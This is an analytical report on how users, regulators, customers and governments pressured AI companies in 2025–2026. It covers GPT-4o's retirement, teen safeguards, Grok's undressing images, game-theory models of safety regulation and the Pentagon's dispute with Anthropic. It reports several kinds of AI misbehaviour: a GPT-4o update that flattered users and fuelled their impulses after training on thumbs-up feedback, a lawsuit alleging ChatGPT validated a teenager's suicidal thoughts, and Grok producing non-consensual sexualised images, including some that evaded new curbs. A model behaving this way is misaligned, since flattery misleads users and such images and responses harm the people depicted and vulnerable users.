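GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made it sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for models that single-mindedly pursue human approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

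OpenAI's use of user feedback was part of the cause. In reinforcement learning, the company combines several reward signals to score each answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user feedback counts for 20 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8. This can happen even if users don't want a sycophantic assistant, as long as they reward flattery in individual answers.

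Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' reaction. By Sunday 27 April it had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

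OpenAI then promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when user tests looked good. This gave its expert testers more power to overrule what users appeared to want. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also conceded that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users.

### The protest over GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that consumers got no notice. Users protested on Reddit and on X, using the hashtag #keep4o there. On 8 August, Sam Altman told them that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it back. He promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

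Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, linked OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o to customers leaving. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a popular Reddit post by a user who said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. Any company trying to keep its subscribers might have done the same, so the decision does not need a two-level explanation. Free users, who had no subscription to cancel, did not get the model back.

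In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest, written by only 381 accounts. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. Lai argues that losing the choice of model turned private grievances into a protest about users' rights, although the data show only an association between the two complaints.

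A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent cited trust or a continuing relationship, 29 per cent users' rights and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent model. These shares are approximate because Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts.

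People disagree about how much a developer should defer to such users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the protest expressed grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If so, keeping the model in response to the protest would preserve the quality that made it risky. But this explanation fits users who were attached to GPT-4o better than those who had built their work around it and lost it overnight.

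Under a compromise OpenAI adopted in September 2025, paying users could still select GPT-4o, but ChatGPT could switch their sensitive or emotional conversations to another model. The users most attached to GPT-4o therefore lost it for some of the conversations they valued most.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that the protesters' feedback had shaped the personality of later models and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that percentage included free users, it understated demand, because only paying users could choose the model. If ChatGPT had 100 million daily users, 0.1 per cent would be 100,000 people.

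Wu found that the protest peaked around the February retirement, but this time OpenAI did not give way. OpenAI said most users had already moved to newer models, so it had fewer customers to lose than in August. The number of people likely to leave seems to have mattered more than the number of complaints.

### Teenagers, lawsuits and sexual content

Some users wanted a warmer ChatGPT, but others wanted it to behave less like a companion. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discussed methods of self-harm with him. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of its protections could become less reliable in long conversations, according to The Indian Express' *Why ChatGPT is launching a teen version with stronger safeguards* (2026).

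In September the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about child safety. They were also reviewing OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure, so the company had a strong reason to satisfy them. OpenAI introduced parental controls later that month.

OpenAI did not start rolling out a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers until 18 August 2026. In *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, Bonifacic (2026) reported that OpenAI would try to enrol all young users automatically. The teen version avoids romantic and sexual conversations, limits material about self-harm, and discourages the model from presenting itself as conscious or emotionally attached to the user.

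OpenAI estimates a user's age from signals such as the subjects they discuss, when they use ChatGPT and how long they have had their account. Adults it mistakes for teenagers can verify their age. A stricter setting would identify more teenagers but inconvenience more adults.

The new version also alerts parents to conversations about violence and eating disorders. In The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI запускает отдельную версию ChatGPT для подростков*, Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of work on teenagers and families, says these alerts took so long because the company had to weigh a teenager's privacy against the severity of the possible harm. OpenAI was also fighting several lawsuits and preparing for a possible record share sale, so investors may have wanted it to reduce its legal risks.

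Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and companions, went further, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. In 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide after extensive use of a Character.AI chatbot. Bereaved families had sued both OpenAI and Character.AI, but the two companies' products were different. Jonas said that 90 per cent of teenagers used ChatGPT for studying. OpenAI could keep offering minors study help without companionship, while Character.AI had much less to offer them once it removed open-ended chat.

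OpenAI had meanwhile promised adults more freedom, and in October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for them. When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). Child-safety advocates worried that the material would reach minors, and the entrepreneur Mark Cuban predicted that parents would not trust OpenAI's age filters (Fortune, 2025).

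OpenAI was working on an adult version of ChatGPT in January 2026 but had shelved it indefinitely by late March. *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (The Next Web, 2026) attributes the decision to objections from staff, investors and advisors. There was still no launch date in September, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), from the Brazilian newspaper column Crítica.

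If that account is right, Altman's constituents stopped him from keeping a public promise, which resembles involuntary defection. But OpenAI also shut down its Sora video app that week, and a planned $1 billion investment from Disney collapsed. OpenAI may have been dropping projects that distracted from its main business, in which case the objections only added to the reasons it already had.

| Demand | Who pressed for it | What OpenAI did | Time taken |
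|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the flattery | Users and some of OpenAI's testers | Began restoring the earlier model | 3 days after full release |
| Bring back GPT-4o | Subscribers | Restored it for all paying users | 5 days |
| Keep GPT-4o permanently | Some subscribers | Retired it with 15 days' notice | Demand refused |
| Protect teenagers | Families and state officials | Added parental controls, then a teen version | About a month, then about a year after the Raine lawsuit |
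| Allow erotica | Some adult users | Announced it, then shelved it | Shelved after 5 months |

How quickly OpenAI responded is a poor measure of each group's influence. It could restore an old model within days, but it had to build and test a system for estimating age. The families' demands also led to more lasting changes than the subscribers' protest did.

Some people affected by these decisions had little say in them. Parents and officials mostly spoke for teenagers, although the new controls also limited teenagers' privacy. Families of people killed in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, sued OpenAI after learning that it had blocked the teenage attacker's account months earlier without telling the police. They were not complaining as customers, so they could not pressure the company by cancelling a subscription.

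### What business customers obtained

A business that builds a product on a developer's model can lose money if the model suddenly changes. OpenAI gives these customers more time to adapt than it gave consumers in August 2025. Companies and educational institutions can keep some older models for a limited period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that retired models would remain available through the API, which connects a customer's software to a model. But according to Wu, on 17 February 2026 OpenAI removed the API version of GPT-4o that followed ChatGPT's updates, leaving customers with an older fixed version.

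Businesses also wanted protection from copyright claims. In September 2023 Microsoft said customers were asking whether they could use its Copilot assistants without worrying about such claims. It promised to defend commercial customers in court and pay any damages, provided they had used its built-in content filters. OpenAI made a similar promise to business customers and developers that November. These promises shift a legal risk from customers to the AI companies, and Microsoft's condition also gives customers a reason to leave the filters on.

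Safeguards against misuse can also block legitimate work by security and biology researchers. OpenAI has responded with verified-access programmes. In August 2025 it announced a less restricted version of GPT-5 for vetted life-science customers, and in February 2026 it introduced a programme for people doing defensive cybersecurity work. Customers get fewer refusals in return for proving who they are and accepting more scrutiny. OpenAI decides whom to admit, unlike in releases limited to government-approved partners.

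These programmes show that OpenAI changed its product, but not that customers forced it to, since sellers have an interest in presenting any new service as a response to demand. The evidence would be stronger if a customer refused to sign until the developer changed a safeguard, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over usage limits. A promise to pay legal damages is also worth more than a general claim that a product is secure, because the customer can enforce the promise in court.

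### Who should have to make a model safe

Developers and deployers can each make a product safer, and each would prefer the other to pay for it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this as a game. A regulator first announces minimum safety levels for the developer, the deployer or both. The two companies then agree on how to share the revenue. The developer builds the model to a chosen safety level, and the deployer, which the paper calls a domain specialist, can raise that level while adapting the model. If either company withdraws, both get nothing.

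| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | Safety level the developer reaches |
| β₁ | Final safety level after the deployer's work |
| δ | Developer's share of the revenue |
| r | Revenue from each unit of final safety |
| c₀, c₁ | Cost of safety work for the developer and the deployer |
| θ | Minimum safety level set by the regulator, which can differ for each company |

In the simplest version, the payoffs are:

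- Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Deployer: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Each company receives its share of the revenue and pays for its own safety work. The squared terms mean that each additional unit of safety costs more than the last.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue evenly. Without regulation, the developer builds the model to a safety level of 0.25, because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The deployer adds another 0.25 for the same reason, so the final level is 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, which leaves 0.1875.

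Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer to reach a safety level of 0.49 and requires nothing of the developer. The developer can stop spending on safety and leave the deployer to meet the requirement alone. The deployer would earn 0.245 and spend about 0.24, which is still slightly better than withdrawing. The developer keeps its whole 0.245, so it prefers this to the unregulated outcome. Final safety falls from 0.5, its level without regulation, to 0.49.

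Without the rule, the developer could not have done this, because the deployer would have added only 0.25 and revenue would have fallen. The rule guarantees the developer a minimum level of safety that someone else has to pay for. With an even split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. A minimum of 0.38 would be worse than one of 0.49, since final safety would fall to 0.38.

Regulating both the developer and the deployer can avoid the problem. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the deployer must reach 1, each receives 0.5 in revenue, spends 0.25 and keeps 0.25.

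| Minimum safety level | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the deployer only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the deployer only | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the deployer | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict rule on only the deployer also raises safety to 1 in this example, but the developer takes all the profit. The rule on the developer makes the two companies share the cost.

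The companies could not reach the last outcome through promises alone. Once the developer had built the model to 0.5, the deployer would get more by stopping at 0.75 (0.3125 instead of 0.25). That would leave the developer with only 0.125, less than it would get with no safety agreement. Knowing this, the developer would invest less in the first place. Regulation lets each company rely on the other, so both have a reason to ask for it.

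Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the game, some weak rule on the deployer will reduce safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. When the companies can renegotiate their shares under the 0.49 minimum, the developer takes about 88 per cent of the revenue and the deployer makes no profit, but safety still falls to 0.49. In simulations of 49,686 games in which companies could also invest in performance, weak rules again sometimes reduced safety.

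The result is relevant to the 2023 plan by France, Germany and Italy to regulate AI applications but not models. It does not prove that their plan would have made AI less safe, because it holds only if the rule is weaker than what companies would do voluntarily and customers pay more for a safer product. If customers cared only about getting fewer refusals, companies would have little reason to invest in safety without a rule, so a weak rule would displace little voluntary safety.

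The model also assumes deployers can only add safety, but in practice a deployer that fine-tunes an AI system can weaken its safeguards, sometimes by accident. The model has only one developer, whereas a real deployer might switch to a rival developer that did more of the safety work itself.

### Whether users can judge whom to trust

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users who decide whether to trust an AI system enough to use it, whereas users in Laufer and colleagues' game make no decisions. Developers decide whether to follow safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. The paper uses evolutionary game theory, in which members of each group tend to copy others who are doing better instead of calculating the best strategy in advance.

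Users benefit from safe AI, but unsafe AI benefits them less or harms them. In one of the paper's examples, compliance costs a developer 0.5 and the penalty for being caught breaking the rules is 1.5. If everyone uses AI, developers do better by complying only when more than a third of regulators enforce the rules. But enforcement costs regulators money, and in the basic model they receive the same funding whether they enforce or not. They therefore stop enforcing, and developers stop complying. Users then keep using AI only if even an unsafe system benefits them.

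The outcome can improve if users trust AI only where the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that neglects enforcement then loses the funding that comes from people using AI. Suppose that funding is worth 4 and enforcement costs 0.5. If developers comply, the regulator gains from enforcing as long as more than one in eight users are this careful. If enforcement costs 5, the cost exceeds the funding even when every user is careful. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend helping regulators with the cost of evaluating advanced models and telling users which regulators are effective.

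The history of GPT-4o raises doubts about how well users can fill this role. In April 2025, users in the trial liked an update that OpenAI withdrew days after releasing it. In August, many protesters kept using ChatGPT while demanding a different model, a choice the game does not allow. Users can judge whether an assistant is pleasant much more easily than whether a regulator has tested it properly.

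*Trust or Check?* (2026) measures trust by how rarely users check what a system does. It finds that users need easy ways to check, because otherwise companies can shift more and more risk onto them. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) uses language models to simulate users, developers and regulators, but people might respond differently to the same incentives.

Neither Laufer and colleagues nor Alalawi and colleagues tested their models against real decisions by companies or users. To test Laufer and colleagues' model, researchers would need to know how much developers and deployers spend on safety and how they divide revenue, before and after a rule takes effect. The EU could provide some of this evidence, because its duties for general-purpose models began more than two years before those for most high-risk systems are due to start. To test Alalawi and colleagues' model of trust, researchers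 would need a case where users noticed a change in a regulator's reputation, and data on whether those users then used AI less.

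## The international response to Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking Grok, the xAI chatbot built into X, to undress people in photos. A user could reply to a stranger's picture by telling Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. Avoiding Grok did not protect them, because other people could still use it on their photos. Governments in Europe, Asia and North America responded within weeks, each under its own laws.

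### How many images Grok made

AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53 per cent contained people in "minimal attire", mostly women. About 2 per cent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The 2 per cent figure is approximate because Google's Gemini model judged the ages, and it may include some 18-year-old adults.

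The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children (Tom's Guide, *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images*). The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* gives a lower figure of at least 1.8 million in nine days, but this covers only images of women. A third analysis found about 6,700 images an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January.

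The first two estimates come to roughly 11,400 and 8,300 an hour, so all three are similar even though they cover different days. None of them is a count of illegal images, because the law differs between countries.

### January 2026 day by day

| Date | Governments | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | French ministers reported Grok's images to prosecutors. An Indian member of parliament complained to the IT ministry | Musk joked about a Grok image of a toaster in a bikini |
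| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, asked X to explain itself by 9 January | |
| 5–9 January | The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok | |
| 9 January | Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, raised the possibility of banning X. Japan asked X's local subsidiary for improvements | Grok's X account stopped making images for users who did not pay |
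| 10 January | Indonesia blocked Grok | Musk accused Britain of looking for an excuse for censorship |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocked Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opened a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opened an investigation | X restricted the editing of real people's photos and announced blocks by country |
| 16 January | The Philippines blocked Grok | |
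| 21 January | The Philippines lifted its block | xAI had promised to remove certain tools |
| 23 January | Malaysia lifted its block. A group of 35 American attorneys general sent xAI a list of demands | X had announced further safety measures |
| 26 January | The European Commission opened a formal investigation | |

Only the three Southeast Asian governments cut off access. Britain, the Commission and California opened investigations, which can lead to penalties but take much longer. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* describes an earlier Commission order that required X to keep its internal records on Grok until the end of 2026. The order preserved evidence but did not decide whether X had broken the law.

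In India, Priyanka Chaturvedi asked the ministry to review Grok's safeguards, but her complaint could not compel xAI to act. Japan's AI law contained no explicit penalties.

The European Commission investigated X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act against model developers, so it made little difference that xAI had signed only one chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the case covers whether X assessed the risks of adding Grok's features before releasing them.

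### Which threats changed xAI's policy

xAI restricted Grok's X account to paying users on 9 January, before any government had blocked the chatbot. The change came on the day of Ofcom's deadline and Starmer's remarks, so British pressure is a more likely cause than the Asian blocks. It was a small concession, because people could still edit photos free of charge with X's own editing button or with Grok's separate app and website. The American attorneys general later demanded safeguards that did more than put the images behind a paywall, as Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content* reports.

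On 14 January, X went further and said that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. A separate restriction on generating images of real people in such clothing applied only where those images were illegal, according to Cyber Daily's *X claims fix of Grok nudity generation* (2026). xAI could therefore still let users generate them in countries with weaker laws.

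By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom had opened its investigation. X probably earned less in Indonesia, a country of about 280 million people, than in Britain or the United States. But Indonesia's block took effect at once and showed other governments that they could do the same. Britain could threaten a larger loss, because Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A company with £2 billion of such revenue could be fined up to £200 million.

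A British ban was less likely than Starmer's remarks suggested. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it would need a court order to block a site, that the law sets a high bar for one, and that investigations typically take months. The EU is a bigger market than Britain and had fined X €120 million in late 2025 for other breaches, so X had reason to take the EU seriously. But the Commission opened its Grok case only after the main changes. California's investigation began on the same day as those changes, so it had little time to cause them.

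The timing of both changes best matches Britain's combination of a deadline, a formal investigation and a possible ban. But this is weak evidence that British pressure caused them, because public anger and pressure from other governments were growing at the same time. Three Democratic senators had also asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, which would have affected users in many countries.

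The blocks are more clearly connected to what xAI promised afterwards. The Philippines restored access after xAI committed to removing particular tools, and Malaysia did so after X announced more safeguards. Indonesia followed on 1 February. These governments could immediately restore the access xAI wanted, whereas Ofcom welcomed the January changes but continued its investigation.

### Whether the restrictions worked

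TechSpot mentioned reports that users could easily get around the new restrictions almost as soon as X announced them. On 3 February, Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) described a test in which Grok sometimes produced sexualised images even when nine of the agency's reporters told it that the people in the photos did not consent. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reported that Grok's public account was no longer producing as many images as before.

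A test by nine reporters shows that Grok could still make the images, but not how often its safeguards failed across all users. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform still hosted such material.

xAI had made most progress on the images that everyone could see. This was also where Ofcom had most power. Britain's Online Safety Act covers images that users share with each other, but generally not those a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet. If a private image is pornographic, the service must check users' ages. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. Legal pressure may have led xAI to concentrate on the public account, but so might embarrassment, since that account caused most of the bad publicity.

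### Why American objections were weaker

Some American politicians treated the foreign response as an attack on free speech. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of Congress, called for sanctions against Britain if it banned X. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by EU Over Grok’s Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) said the Commission's investigation risked further criticism from the White House.

This was milder than the broader American campaign against European technology rules, which included tariff threats from the president. Luna's threat also depended on a ban that never happened. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January that the federal government had done little about Grok at home either.

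Domestic politics made Grok's images hard to defend in the United States. Sexual images of children are illegal under federal law, and the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) shows that officials from both parties wanted xAI to act. The U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI* lists Republican-led states such as Utah, Idaho and Oklahoma among the signatories. The signatories asked xAI to stop Grok from producing the images, remove existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content.

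If the White House had called the demands from London and Brussels censorship, it would also have been criticising officials from its own party, who had made the same demands. It did not have this problem with the Code of Practice, which American developers also wanted to weaken.

The US government was more willing to defend X on other subjects. In September 2026 the Justice Department supported X's court challenge to the €120 million fine, accusing the Commission of "regulatory overreach". Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* reports that the fine was over X's blue checkmarks, which regulators said could expose users to scams. If X wins, the ruling could still help it in the Grok case, because the Justice Department disputes the Commission's authority over American companies.

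### Investigations and lawsuits

By early December 2026, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had fined X over Grok's images.

| Where | Action | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Ofcom investigation, from 12 January | Still open in October, with no finding |
| European Union | Commission investigation, from 26 January | Undecided in December |
| France | Criminal investigation that expanded to include the images | Police searched X's Paris offices in February; Musk missed a hearing in April |
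| Canada | Privacy investigation | Regulator found in June that Grok had broken privacy law |
| Oregon and Virginia | Consumer protection lawsuits, from 23 November | Seeking penalties, damages and court orders |

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) describes one concession from X. Ofcom found that accounts without age verification could still see pornography on X in certain circumstances, and X fixed this immediately. In October, Ofcom set aside its work on protecting children from pornography to concentrate on illegal content, but it did not clear X and can return to the subject. The flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok, so the fix does not show that the main problem was solved.

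The Commission's case may depend on whether Grok counts as part of X. Large platforms must assess the risks of their services, but X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports. In one of them, it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission accepted the omission, a platform could avoid assessing a dangerous feature by treating it as a separate service.

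Vergnolle also describes intense American pressure on Europe to enforce the law less strictly. That might have slowed the Commission, but ten months is not unusual for its cases. It took two years to fine X in an earlier case, and inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports that some cases against other platforms have run for years. The Commission says it needs evidence that will survive a court challenge.

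Oregon and Virginia were the first American states to sue over the images, after Baltimore and several individuals, including three teenagers from Tennessee, sued earlier in the year. The states are suing SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns xAI. They claim that the company deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Musk had praised X's user growth during the scandal. No court has decided the case yet, but if the states are right, user demand gave the company a reason to resist restrictions.

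### New laws after the scandal

Britain made it illegal from 6 February to create intimate images of people without their consent or to ask someone else to do so. Parliament had already passed the law in 2025, so the scandal probably influenced only when the offence took effect. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

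The scandal had more influence on the EU's ban on "nudification" systems, which Parliament added to the AI Act that year. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* links the ban to outrage over Grok, whose images included a fake picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to research by a German think tank reported by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act.

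Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law when it had not fully enforced the Digital Services Act. Her criticism is strongest for images on X, which that act already covered. But the ban also applies to AI systems outside large social networks, such as a separate app that makes images for one user at a time, and better enforcement against X would not have reached those systems.

### Acting without a joint agreement

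These governments acted quickly partly because they did not have to negotiate a common position first and could use existing powers without new votes in their legislatures. There is no sign that xAI's investors or staff had to approve the restrictions or tried to stop them. Bad publicity and possible penalties therefore seem enough to explain why the company removed the most visible images and kept as much of the product as it could.

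Penalties threatened by different countries add up only when a company has to make the same decision for every country. Suppose an image feature earns £30 million a month worldwide, including £1 million in each of ten countries that each threaten a penalty of £4 million a month. If the company must keep or remove the feature everywhere, it removes it, because the penalties would total £40 million a month. If it can block the feature by country, it blocks it in those ten, loses £10 million a month and keeps earning £20 million elsewhere.

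xAI used both approaches. It stopped its public account from editing real people's photos everywhere, but restricted some other images only where they were illegal. People in countries without such laws therefore got less protection from the foreign pressure.

The governments also had no common test for deciding when Grok was safe enough to restore. Indonesia, the last of the three to lift its block, did so two days before Reuters published its findings. The three governments may have cared mainly about the public images, which had become less common. But if they wanted to stop Grok from making such images at all, they gave up their strongest leverage too early. A shared test could have helped them avoid this without requiring identical laws.

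## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over usage limits

In late 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove the remaining limits on how the military could use Claude, whereas the governments that investigated Grok wanted xAI to restrict its model. Anthropic refused to give up two of the limits. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a risk to national security instead of just switching to another supplier.

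### The contract and the two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). By the time of the award, the military had its own version of the model, Claude Gov, and had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

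Anthropic's usage policy was looser for the military than for the public. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select a target and launch a strike by itself. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

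That autumn the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Starting in December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. In a speech that month, he rejected models "that won't allow you to fight wars" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*).

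When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to the military or as essential to it.

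Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. The government's lawyers later conceded that he had no legal authority for that ban.

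Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two procurement laws. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reports that no American company had publicly received such a designation before.

### What each side argued

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Its objection to surveillance was also partly technical, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But Amodei also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, in which case a promise to use Claude lawfully would give little protection.

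The Pentagon's strongest argument was that a supplier should not decide what the military may do. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, supported the government in a brief that it summarises in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argued that officials who answer to the public must make decisions about war, and that a supplier able to withhold technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

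As an example of how this could go wrong, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told officials in December 2025 to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits. If his account is accurate, officers might have had to wait for Anthropic's permission during an attack. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

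The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon's spokesman said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two limits would have done little to restrict the military in practice. The Pentagon's objection makes more sense if it was about who would decide whether a disputed use broke the limits.

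Michael later described the limits more broadly. In a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic would not allow "battlefield management applications" or weapons development. But Lin found that Anthropic had offered to drop everything except its two limits.

Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, criticises contract terms as an undemocratic and fragile way to limit a government's use of AI. Anthropic could have dropped its limits at any time, as it dropped its promise to pause development that same month. But Gantt also says that the most important limits on the government's use of AI were in contracts, not laws. Removing them would not have replaced them with democratic limits.

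### Who stood behind Anthropic

There is little evidence that Anthropic's staff forced Amodei to hold out. On 27 February he wrote to them that the company had kept to its limits with integrity, which suggests he expected their support but not that they had demanded he refuse. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders disagreed with each other. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, he said that the company's head of policy, Sarah Heck, had told officials she was trying to make Amodei "rational". Michael was responding to Heck's testimony against the Pentagon, so his account needs independent confirmation.

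Employees of rival companies also backed Anthropic. In the California case, 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief as individuals in the Washington case.

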